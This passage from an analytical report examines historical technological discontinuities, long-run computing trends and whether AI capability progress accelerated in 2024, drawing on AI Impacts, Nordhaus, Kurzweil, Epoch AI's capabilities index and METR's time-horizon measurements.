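where c and d are constants, and on this curve all eleven jumps disappear. The *Great Eastern* shrinks to 11 years ahead, which is the most it could be, because the curve reaches infinity about 11 years later, in 1869. Ships of unlimited size did not follow, so the hyperbola was a bad forecast too. Tonnage and displacement (the weight of the ship) in the Royal Navy account for 17 of the project's 88 jumps, so nearly a fifth of the total depends on the shape the researchers chose for these two curves.

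### Famous inventions without a jump

Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in US deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015. Grace (2020) adds that the fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Penicillin seemed hardly more effective than the older drug for patients who took their treatment, but it was much less unpleasant, so more patients probably took it. Rough evidence also suggests that the overall burden of treatment, including expense and suffering, was already falling quickly before penicillin.

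Nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in cost either. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or about $111,000 with development costs included. The comparison is weak because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear price covers the whole bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an essay on the same figures, compares the cost per person killed. By that measure, the first bombs were roughly as expensive as firebombing, even with development costs included, and by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper.

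AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest where people care most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The project's counts fit this idea. Sixteen of its trends track product features that are useful but not the main purpose, such as the size of ships. These trends contain 73 of the 88 jumps, or 4.6 per trend. Six other trends measure more directly how well a product does its job, and they contain only two jumps, neither large. However, six trends is a small sample, and the researchers chose each trend's category themselves.

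Some jumps also come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. Early aircraft could not cross the Atlantic, so they could not compete for the record for the fastest crossing. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners if it had had the range. By 1919, when an aircraft first crossed without stopping, it flew about four times as fast as a liner, and the record jumped by 351 years' worth of progress. A forecaster could have seen this jump coming by following the speed and range of aircraft separately, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

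### How far selection inflates the count

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 per cent. But the researchers were looking for jumps, and they say their cases are heavily skewed towards them. Discover, a science magazine, reported that the group also paid bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical cases. The researchers therefore describe their result as at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

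The choice of measure inflates the count further. The telegraph's 1858 jump is in the speed of sending a 140-character message. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and a measure based on long letters would show no jump that year. Since 1800, the altitude record for man-made objects has jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend five times. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one such jump in the altitude reached by a person, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which put the record 23 years ahead.

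Gaps in early records exaggerate jumps, because a missing advance makes the earlier rate look slower and the next known advance look bigger. In AI Impacts' data, the tallest structure measured 5 metres in 10,000 BCE and 13 metres in 4000 BCE, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. If people had built one 30-metre tower in 3000 BCE and left no trace of it, the pyramid would have been about 2,500 years ahead of trend instead of 8,500. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts thinks missing records could easily explain this.

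Some of the 12 trends also share an event, so they are not all independent. The 1919 flight counts once for passengers and once for military payloads, and the Pyramid of Djoser counts in several lists of tall structures. The count of ten events avoids this repetition, but there is no matching count of events that could have caused a jump and did not.

Other features of the method may hide real jumps. A researcher can call a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear, so a sudden advance in a noisy series does not qualify. For example, the price of books fell sharply after the printing press arrived in Europe, but it may have fallen just as sharply when paper replaced parchment. A commenter on Sempere's later work argued that anyone who searches enough archives can make almost any development look continuous. The commenter proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the people it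 affected. European shipbuilding may have advanced smoothly, but the Aztecs encountered large ships suddenly.

### What base rate is left?

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps, and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. He found big jumps in 12 of them, or 24 per cent. Even if the 50 were a random sample of technologies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 38 per cent. Sempere also warned that his own interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

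Sempere's 24 per cent isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 32 per cent. He had no data series for most technologies, and guessed that a third of his big jumps would count as large and robust after closer study. That leaves 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10 per cent. A reply from the AI Impacts side pointed out that the 32 per cent is the share with such a jump among promising candidates, chosen through suggestions and a first check that left out most technologies. It also noted that some of Sempere's entries are as broad as robotics. A broad field is more likely to include a jump because it contains many technologies.

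The two projects seem to agree on the yearly rate of jumps, which is what a forecaster needs. AI Impacts' trends averaged 0.001 large robust jumps each per year, or about a 0.1 per cent chance a year. Sempere estimated that a technology which ever makes such a jump has about a 1 per cent chance of making it in a given year. If 10 per cent of technologies ever make one, the overall chance is also 0.1 per cent a year.

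The two estimates agree less than they seem to, because both depend on how the early years are counted. Sempere's 1 per cent comes from an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. When he counted from each technology's first mention, the average wait was 1,055 years and the rate was a tenth as high. AI Impacts' rate is only about 0.02 per cent a year if every year of every trend counts equally, mostly because some trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, so a rate based on modern data alone might be higher.

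If a measure wasn't chosen because it looked abrupt, a reasonable starting estimate for its chance of a large robust jump is about one in a thousand per year, though this could easily be several times too high or too low. At that rate, the chance is 1 per cent over ten years and 2.5 per cent over 25. But a forecaster who follows 40 independent measures for 25 years should expect to see about one such jump, and people will remember it and suggest it for later collections of historical jumps.

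These rates are for jumps, but changes in a trend's pace matter more over 25 years. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. At least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps therefore also changed pace, compared with at most one of the 18 without. If the pattern is real, more fast progress may follow a jump. But Grace called it a quick observation that needs checking, and the researchers judged both the jumps and the changes of pace from the same data. A faster pace may also be brief. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

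## Has computing advanced at a steady, rising or broken pace?

Computing has a longer record of fast improvement than almost any other technology. Some authors read that record as steady exponential growth, others as smooth acceleration, and others as a break in the 1940s. They use different measures and starting dates, and disagree about how good the early machines were.

### Three records

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, the version now known as Moore's law. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The number thus grew by 34 log points a year, doubling every 2.05 years. But chips only appeared in the late 1950s, so Moore's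 law can't show whether earlier progress was slower.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started earlier and measured something else, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys after inflation. He plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole 20th century. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted the formula

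calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^(t/100) − 11),

where t is the number of years since 1900. This is a double exponential, which means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It is 17 log points a year in 1900, 31 in 1950 and 58 in 2000. Unlike a hyperbola, the curve never reaches infinity, although *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) also discusses growth laws that do.

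Kurzweil explains the acceleration by a feedback loop. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so their knowledge W grows in proportion to the computing power they already have. That alone would give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computing, which grows exponentially at some rate n:

dW/dt = ke^(nt)W.

The growth rate of W is now ke^(nt), so it rises as long as spending does. If spending levelled off, W would keep growing at a constant rate. In his account, each technology eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it, and Moore's law describes only the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators.

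In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) measured the cost of a standard calculation from 1850 to 2006, starting with clerks who worked by hand. No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several performance tests into one index. As a check, a colleague timed plain additions and multiplications on a personal computer. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion on the index.

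Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. From about 1945, the cost of computing fell very quickly. The table compares Nordhaus's estimates with the average rates implied by Kurzweil's formula, both in log points a year.

| Period | Nordhaus: fall in cost | Kurzweil: rise in speed per dollar |
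|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1 | 23 (from 1900) |
| 1945–55 | 45 | 31 |
| 1955–65 | 43 | 35 |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 40 |
| 1975–85 | 22 | 45 |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 51 |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 58 |

### Where the readings part

From 1945 to 2006 the two columns average 47 and 44 log points a year, so Kurzweil and Nordhaus nearly agree on how far computing advanced. But Kurzweil's rate rises in every decade, while Nordhaus's halves over thirty years and then more than triples. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years, which are hard to reconcile with a smooth acceleration.

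In his regression, the estimated change in slope is 6.8 times its standard error at 1945 and 6.3 times at 1985. Both are far above the threshold of about 2.95 for a break whose date is unknown, although errors that persist from year to year would weaken both results. His search for the most likely date of the first break gave 1944, but neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

The main dispute is about the years before 1945. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would make computing about 10,000 times cheaper, whereas Nordhaus's rates make it only 12 times cheaper over the same period. Part of Kurzweil's fast early growth comes from ending the period in 1950, which averages several years of electronic computers with decades of mechanical ones. Nordhaus also counts operating costs, and his regression uses 235 observations instead of Kurzweil's 49 famous machines. Nordhaus's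 early data are poor, with some estimates of the same machine's performance differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between the two results.

The answer also depends on whether one measures speed or cost. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of the 1940s was nearly 100 times as fast as that of 1900–39, but it was so expensive that the cost of a calculation fell only by a factor of about 3.6. A chart of speed therefore shows a large jump in the 1940s, while a chart of cost shows little change at first and then a steep decline.

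A forecaster will see a break in data that start in 1850, but a steady trend in transistor counts that start in 1971. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's essay, claims that the Great Depression and the world wars had no meaningful effect on the long-run curve. Nordhaus's data contradict this, though it may be true of the famous machines on Kurzweil's chart.

### Testing the curves against each other

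Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these shapes on six measures in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). Three measures are how much data a device can store in a given space, how fast it can send data and how fast it can calculate. The other three are what each of these costs. Five of the six series go back to the 19th century. The researchers used only record-setting machines, to avoid needing complete data on ordinary ones.

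Their main model is

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where α and β set the starting level and the pace. If λ is zero, this becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, it is the hyperbola from the start of this report, with b equal to −λ, and the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69b years every year until it reaches zero. The estimates of λ were significantly below zero for all six measures, even after Nagy and colleagues allowed for errors that persist. Constant exponential growth therefore fails over the whole record. The dates at which the curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

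They then fitted a broken line (two straight lines on a logarithmic scale), as in Nordhaus's reading, and a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's. By BIC, the broken line scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to rank the three curves. They also tested a broken line against a single exponential, but they counted the break date as an ordinary extra coefficient, so the p-values are probably too small.

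Nagy and colleagues distrust the broken line for forecasting because a forecaster who accepts two trends has no reason to rule out a third. That is a fair concern, but the hyperbola has a similar problem. Performance can't become infinite, so growth must depart from the hyperbola at some point, and the curve doesn't show when.

### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil believes the acceleration extends far beyond computing. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would see as much progress as about 20,000 years at the 2001 rate. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he charted a series of milestones, plotting how long ago each happened against how long the next took to arrive. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink from billions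 of years to decades.

Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who became one of Kurzweil's main critics. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) describes how he combined lists from 13 sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

A common objection is that people know recent history in more detail. Someone listing the most important events may include several from the past century and only one from a span of a billion years, even if equally important events happened at a steady rate.

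This habit alone could produce the chart. Suppose the compiler of a list picks one event from 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40 years ago, one from 40 to 80, and so on. About 30 such steps reach back to the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, so the list would be slightly longer than Modis's. Each event would be about half as old as the one before it, so the gap between them would be about half the older event's age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A compiler with the same habit in 1900 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1900.

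Defenders of the chart reply that independent lists agree with it. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list without knowing Kurzweil's, and that Panov's list fits a very similar curve, which reaches infinity around 2027. Modis's 13 sources also compiled their lists separately, although *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* notes that one of the 13 was Modis himself.

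This agreement makes it unlikely that Kurzweil simply picked events to suit his theory. It does little to answer the objection about memory, because compilers who all know recent history best would also agree with each other. A better test would compare lists from different periods. If memory explains the pattern, later lists should give later dates for when the gaps shrink to zero. Panov's date of 2027 is about two decades after he made his list, which counts slightly against the simplest version of the objection. But his list spans four billion years, and only its last few events can narrow that date to within decades.

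Another test is whether new milestones arrived when predicted. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his data. The exponential implied five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next one in 2033. He counts none so far and concludes that change is about to slow down. However, he decides what counts as a milestone, and his formula bases a milestone's importance partly on the time until the next one, so nobody can yet calculate the importance of a recent event. The two curves also fitted the earlier data about equally well, except for the most recent point.

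Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues more generally that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In his standard example, when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is only 15 per cent above the S-curve, so it is hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves, and according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he says he and Modis simply disagree about how long the levelling off will take.

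Modis expected the number of transistors in a processor to grow less than eightfold after 2012. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many as Intel's Poulson, the 2012 processor on his chart. The comparison is inexact because Apple's chip includes a large graphics processor, but his limit was probably much too low.

### The effort behind a steady trend

A measure such as chip density avoids the problem of memory, but it shows only the result and leaves out the work behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They divided companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the number of researchers it could pay for, and used the identity

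growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Chip density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year.

A forecaster who looks only at chip density would see a steady trend and might expect it to continue even without more researchers. Suppose companies stopped adding researchers, and research kept getting harder as chips got denser, at the same rate as before. Growth in density would fall from 35 per cent a year to about 21 per cent after ten years and 13 per cent after 25. Over those 25 years, density would rise about 170-fold instead of 6,300-fold. The trend would seem to break, although nothing about the technology had changed when companies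 stopped adding researchers.

Chip factories have also become more expensive to build, and Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost doubles every three years. Production has also grown exponentially in many industries, which makes it hard to say what drives progress. Wright's law links falling costs to the total number of units ever made, while Moore's law links them to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the two laws perform almost equally well. Their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing at its usual rate.

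### Slower processors, cheaper calculations

Growth in processor clock speed, one part of the computing trend, slowed sharply in the mid-2000s. Clock speed is the number of basic steps, or cycles, a processor can take per second. In Nordhaus's data, it grew by 28 log points a year between the 1990s and 2000–06. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, but two decades later the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion.

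Heat was the main obstacle to faster clock speeds. Smaller transistors had been able to run at lower voltages, so engineers could raise clock speeds without making chips much hotter. By about 2005, lowering the voltage further would have caused too much current to leak through the transistors. Companies therefore put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that can be split into parts.

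John Hennessy and David Patterson, in the 2017 edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, estimate that single-processor performance grew by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 and by 23 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011. Growth then fell to 12 per cent a year until 2015 and about 3.5 per cent a year after that. By this measure, computing fell below its earlier trend.

The trend looks different for the fastest supercomputers, whose speed doubled about every 1.3 years from 1965 to 2015, according to Denning (2017). But builders can make a supercomputer faster by adding processors and spending more money. Nordhaus reports that the largest one in 2006 had 131,072 processors.

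Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, grew at a rate between these two extremes. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at once, released from 2006 to 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 28 log points a year. That is less than half the rate Nordhaus found for 1995–2006, although he measured a different kind of machine.

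Kurzweil's formula predicts much faster growth. It gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, but *Halfway to the Singularity*, a blog essay, puts Kurzweil's actual figure for that year about 100 times lower. If the formula was right for 2000, speed per dollar grew by about 46 log points a year between 2000 and 2023, not the 66 it predicted. The lower rate is very close to the average since 1945 in Nordhaus's data. By this measure, computing kept its fast post-war pace, partly because buyers moved to graphics processors and other specialised chips, but it did not accelerate.

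For recent graphics cards, the answer still depends heavily on the measure. At its launch price, Nvidia's RTX 5090 of 2025 performs about 52 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second per $1,000, almost the same as the RTX 4090 of 2022. By the company's headline figure for AI work, the newer card performs twice as many operations per dollar. Most of that gain comes from measuring the newer card with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 8-bit numbers used for the older card.

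## Did AI progress break its trend in 2024?

Records of AI capabilities are much shorter than those of chip density or national output. The longest go back only to 2019. The best-known proposed break in them is in 2024, when the leading systems began to improve roughly twice as fast. A proposed cause is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September of that year.

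### Two measures of AI capability

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark rarely covers many years, because a test that is hard for today's models would have given most models of 2022 a score near zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

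score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. The scale itself is a convention. Epoch gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 a score of 150, and these two values determine the size of a point.

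The research group METR uses a measure with a more familiar unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

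where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.86. The model then succeeds at 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

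Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so acceleration here means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

### The first estimate of a break

Epoch AI first looked for a break in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record. It then fitted a line with one bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

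The BIC score, which penalises extra coefficients, fell from 50.4 for a single line to 47.0 for the bent one. Epoch puts the odds in favour of the bend at 5.7 to 1. These scores imply that the bend removed about 42 per cent of the single line's squared error. That corresponds to a Wald statistic between 9 and 10, slightly above Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for a change in one coefficient at an unknown date. With only 17 points, the threshold is probably too low, as it was in Hansen's GDP example. Record scores also depend on earlier records, so the points are not independent.

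Epoch resampled the data to test the result. The trend with a bend still had the better BIC in about 80 per cent of the samples. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Part of this uncertainty comes from the early scores. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, scored 119, with an interval of 104 to 122.

METR's time horizons gave a similar result, with growth 40 per cent faster from October 2024. But Epoch compared a bent line only with a straight one, so the analysis could not show whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually.

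In a later analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI replaced the single bend with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It counted seven listed models and every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as reasoning, and the rest as non-reasoning.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 10 | 13 |
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
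| Range of scores | 126 to 138 | 137 to 162 |
| Points gained per year | 6 | 14 |
| Value of the line on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

The bottom row shows a jump as well as a change in slope. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. This is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to count a jump. The change in slope matters more, because after ten years the difference between 6 and 14 points a year would come to 80 points, four times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

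### Eight curves, scored on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared breaks with smooth curves, which the first analysis had not done. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability that Epoch built from several benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight restrictions.

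| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant throughout |
| Split by model type | Constant for each type, with separate levels and slopes |
| Broken line | Constant, or changes once if BIC prefers that |
| Log-augmented line | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage |
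| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

These curves describe index points or the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve in the table means that the time horizon itself follows a double exponential, the shape Kurzweil used for computing.

Epoch compared the curves in out-of-sample tests. For the ECI, it first fitted them to models up to June 2024, then moved the cut-off forward one model at a time. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

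Companies released models more often in later years, which can make steady progress look faster because more models set records. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which spreads each gain evenly over the days between two records. Its main conclusions held for all four.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics had sped up since 2023. Splitting the trend by model type, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models, fitted the three measures best overall. But several smooth curves did nearly as well on each measure. Epoch tested the ranking by dropping individual observations, and counted a curve among the best if it came first in at least 5 per cent of these trials. It concluded that no precise growth rate could be established.

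On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of work. A simpler possible explanation is that the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning models, which is too short to measure the old slope well. The result is weak evidence against a general acceleration and hardly any evidence against an acceleration in the other three measures.

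The out-of-sample test still involves some hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none existed. Epoch included the split among its candidates after noticing that faster progress coincided with their arrival. That is a good reason to test the split, but its narrow lead over the smooth curves is less impressive than if someone had proposed the split beforehand.

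Six-month forecasts are also of little help in choosing which curve to use for ten years. Suppose the ECI's rate of progress rose evenly from 6 to 14 points a year over three years. Over the next ten years, the index would gain 140 points if the rate stayed at 14, and 273 points if the rate kept rising as before.

A separate reanalysis of METR's results was also inconclusive. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and fits four paths to the progress of AI models up to December 2025: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that steepen and one that levels off. All four predicted success on the tasks about equally well, but the one that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. None of the four allows for a break. When the analysis includes models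 from before 2023, the data show a bend that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend, but the four paths still score almost the same.

### How the starting date changes the doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated this estimate with a larger set of tasks. The new doubling time depended heavily on which models the fit included.

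| Models since | Doubling time, older 170 tasks | Doubling time, newer 228 tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For models from before 2023, METR had no results on the newer tasks and used the older ones instead.

A more recent fit, with data up to April 2026, changes little. Poleg, whose website charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

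Starting the fit later removes slow years from it. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a new version that November had one of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 151 days measured from the first GPT-4, but every 116 days measured from the second, because the second calculation leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely changed.

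A forecaster would therefore expect doubling times to fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days after a break in 2024, but also under a steady acceleration. Fits with still later starting dates should distinguish the two. A fit that starts in 2025 should give about the same doubling time as one that starts in 2024 if there was a clean break, but a shorter one if the acceleration is steady. However, each later start also leaves fewer models, so noise soon outweighs the difference.

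The choice of method explains why Epoch found growth only 40 per cent faster, while METR's figure since 2024 implies growth 2.2 times as fast as the average since 2019. Epoch used results from the older tasks and required its two lines to meet in October 2024, whereas METR started a new line in January 2024 that did not have to meet the earlier one. The newer tasks also steepened METR's trend by lowering GPT-4's horizon and raising GPT-5's.

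Measurement error is large for any single model. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell in the range of one- to four-hour tasks, and the older suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR has since added tasks, but people had completed only five of the 31 that should take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was plainly better.

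METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the time horizon estimates for the newest models can change. A correction to the fitting method in March 2026 lowered them by up to 20 per cent. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven.

Errors of this size matter less for the trend than for a single model. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. If the true horizon at the end is 40 per cent below the estimate, it doubled only about 7.5 times, or once every 98 days. If the starting estimate is also too low, by as much as the gap between METR's two estimates for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the doubling time is about 117 days, still much shorter than 196 days. Growth since 2024 was therefore probably faster than the long-run average, though perhaps not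 twice as fast.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

Epoch's first estimate puts the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The 90 per cent interval for the date ends on 19 August, still more than three weeks before their release. If the date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

The early date may come from the method of Epoch's first analysis, which required the two pieces of the line to meet and so could not represent a jump. In the later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and rises nearly 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the slower line in early February 2024. A bent line fitted to such data has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow, so a jump in September can easily appear as a bend in spring. The same method gave a date of October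 when applied to METR's data.

However, progress in non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up. In Epoch's later data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. The best non-reasoning model at the end of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, a gain of 0.3 points in nearly a year. A year later, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11.1 points. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. GPT-4's score could be about five points too high, but even then the first year's gain would be under 6 points, roughly half the second year's.

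The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, companies began using more computing power while a model answers, relying more on reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and companies can use it on models that don't write out long chains of steps. Its use on non-reasoning models might explain why they improved faster in 2024, but companies publish too little about their training to check.

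Reasoning models therefore remain the best explanation for the jump in September 2024 and much of the faster progress afterwards, though they probably don't explain all of it. Epoch's comparison can't show what non-reasoning models would have achieved after GPT-4.5, because Epoch classes every later model as a reasoning model.

### Do index points measure equal progress?

Calling 14 points a year faster than 6 assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The ECI formula makes this true by definition. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and equal further steps in capability raise the score to 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Another S-shaped curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but it would space them differently, so the line through their capability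 scores might bend in other places.

This is a particular problem for comparing model types, because the two slopes come from almost separate parts of the scale. Non-reasoning records lie between 126 and 138, and reasoning records lie between 137 and 162. If a point above 137 represented less than half as much improvement as a point below it, both types could have improved at the same pace.

Although METR's measure has a natural unit, doubling from four minutes to eight may not be the same improvement as doubling from four hours to eight. As with chess ratings in Ord's example, forecasters have to choose whether to track the measure or its logarithm before asking whether progress has accelerated.

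The objection has limits, because a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create a jump on a particular date. Some comparisons also use time as their only unit. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the best earlier model had scored 130. Non-reasoning models took more than five months to match it. That time lead would be the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

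The choice of scale matters much more for the slope. Forecasters can't distinguish a sharp bend from a gentle curve using existing data, and a different scale can straighten a gentle curve. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend of 14 points a year therefore also assumes that a point will mean the same thing at scores no model has yet reached.

### Could both measures share an artefact?

The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from 2024. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration if both measures changed from one kind of test to another as models improved, because they would then be less independent.

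Steady AI progress could seem to speed up when models reach the longer tasks in METR's suite, which combines 66 very short tasks with 162 longer ones. A long task often requires many steps to go right, so a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to the whole. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12 to 36 per cent. Longer tasks may therefore show larger differences between models than short ones do.

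METR's own checks suggest that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task well. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its results. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50 per cent line at a shorter task length.

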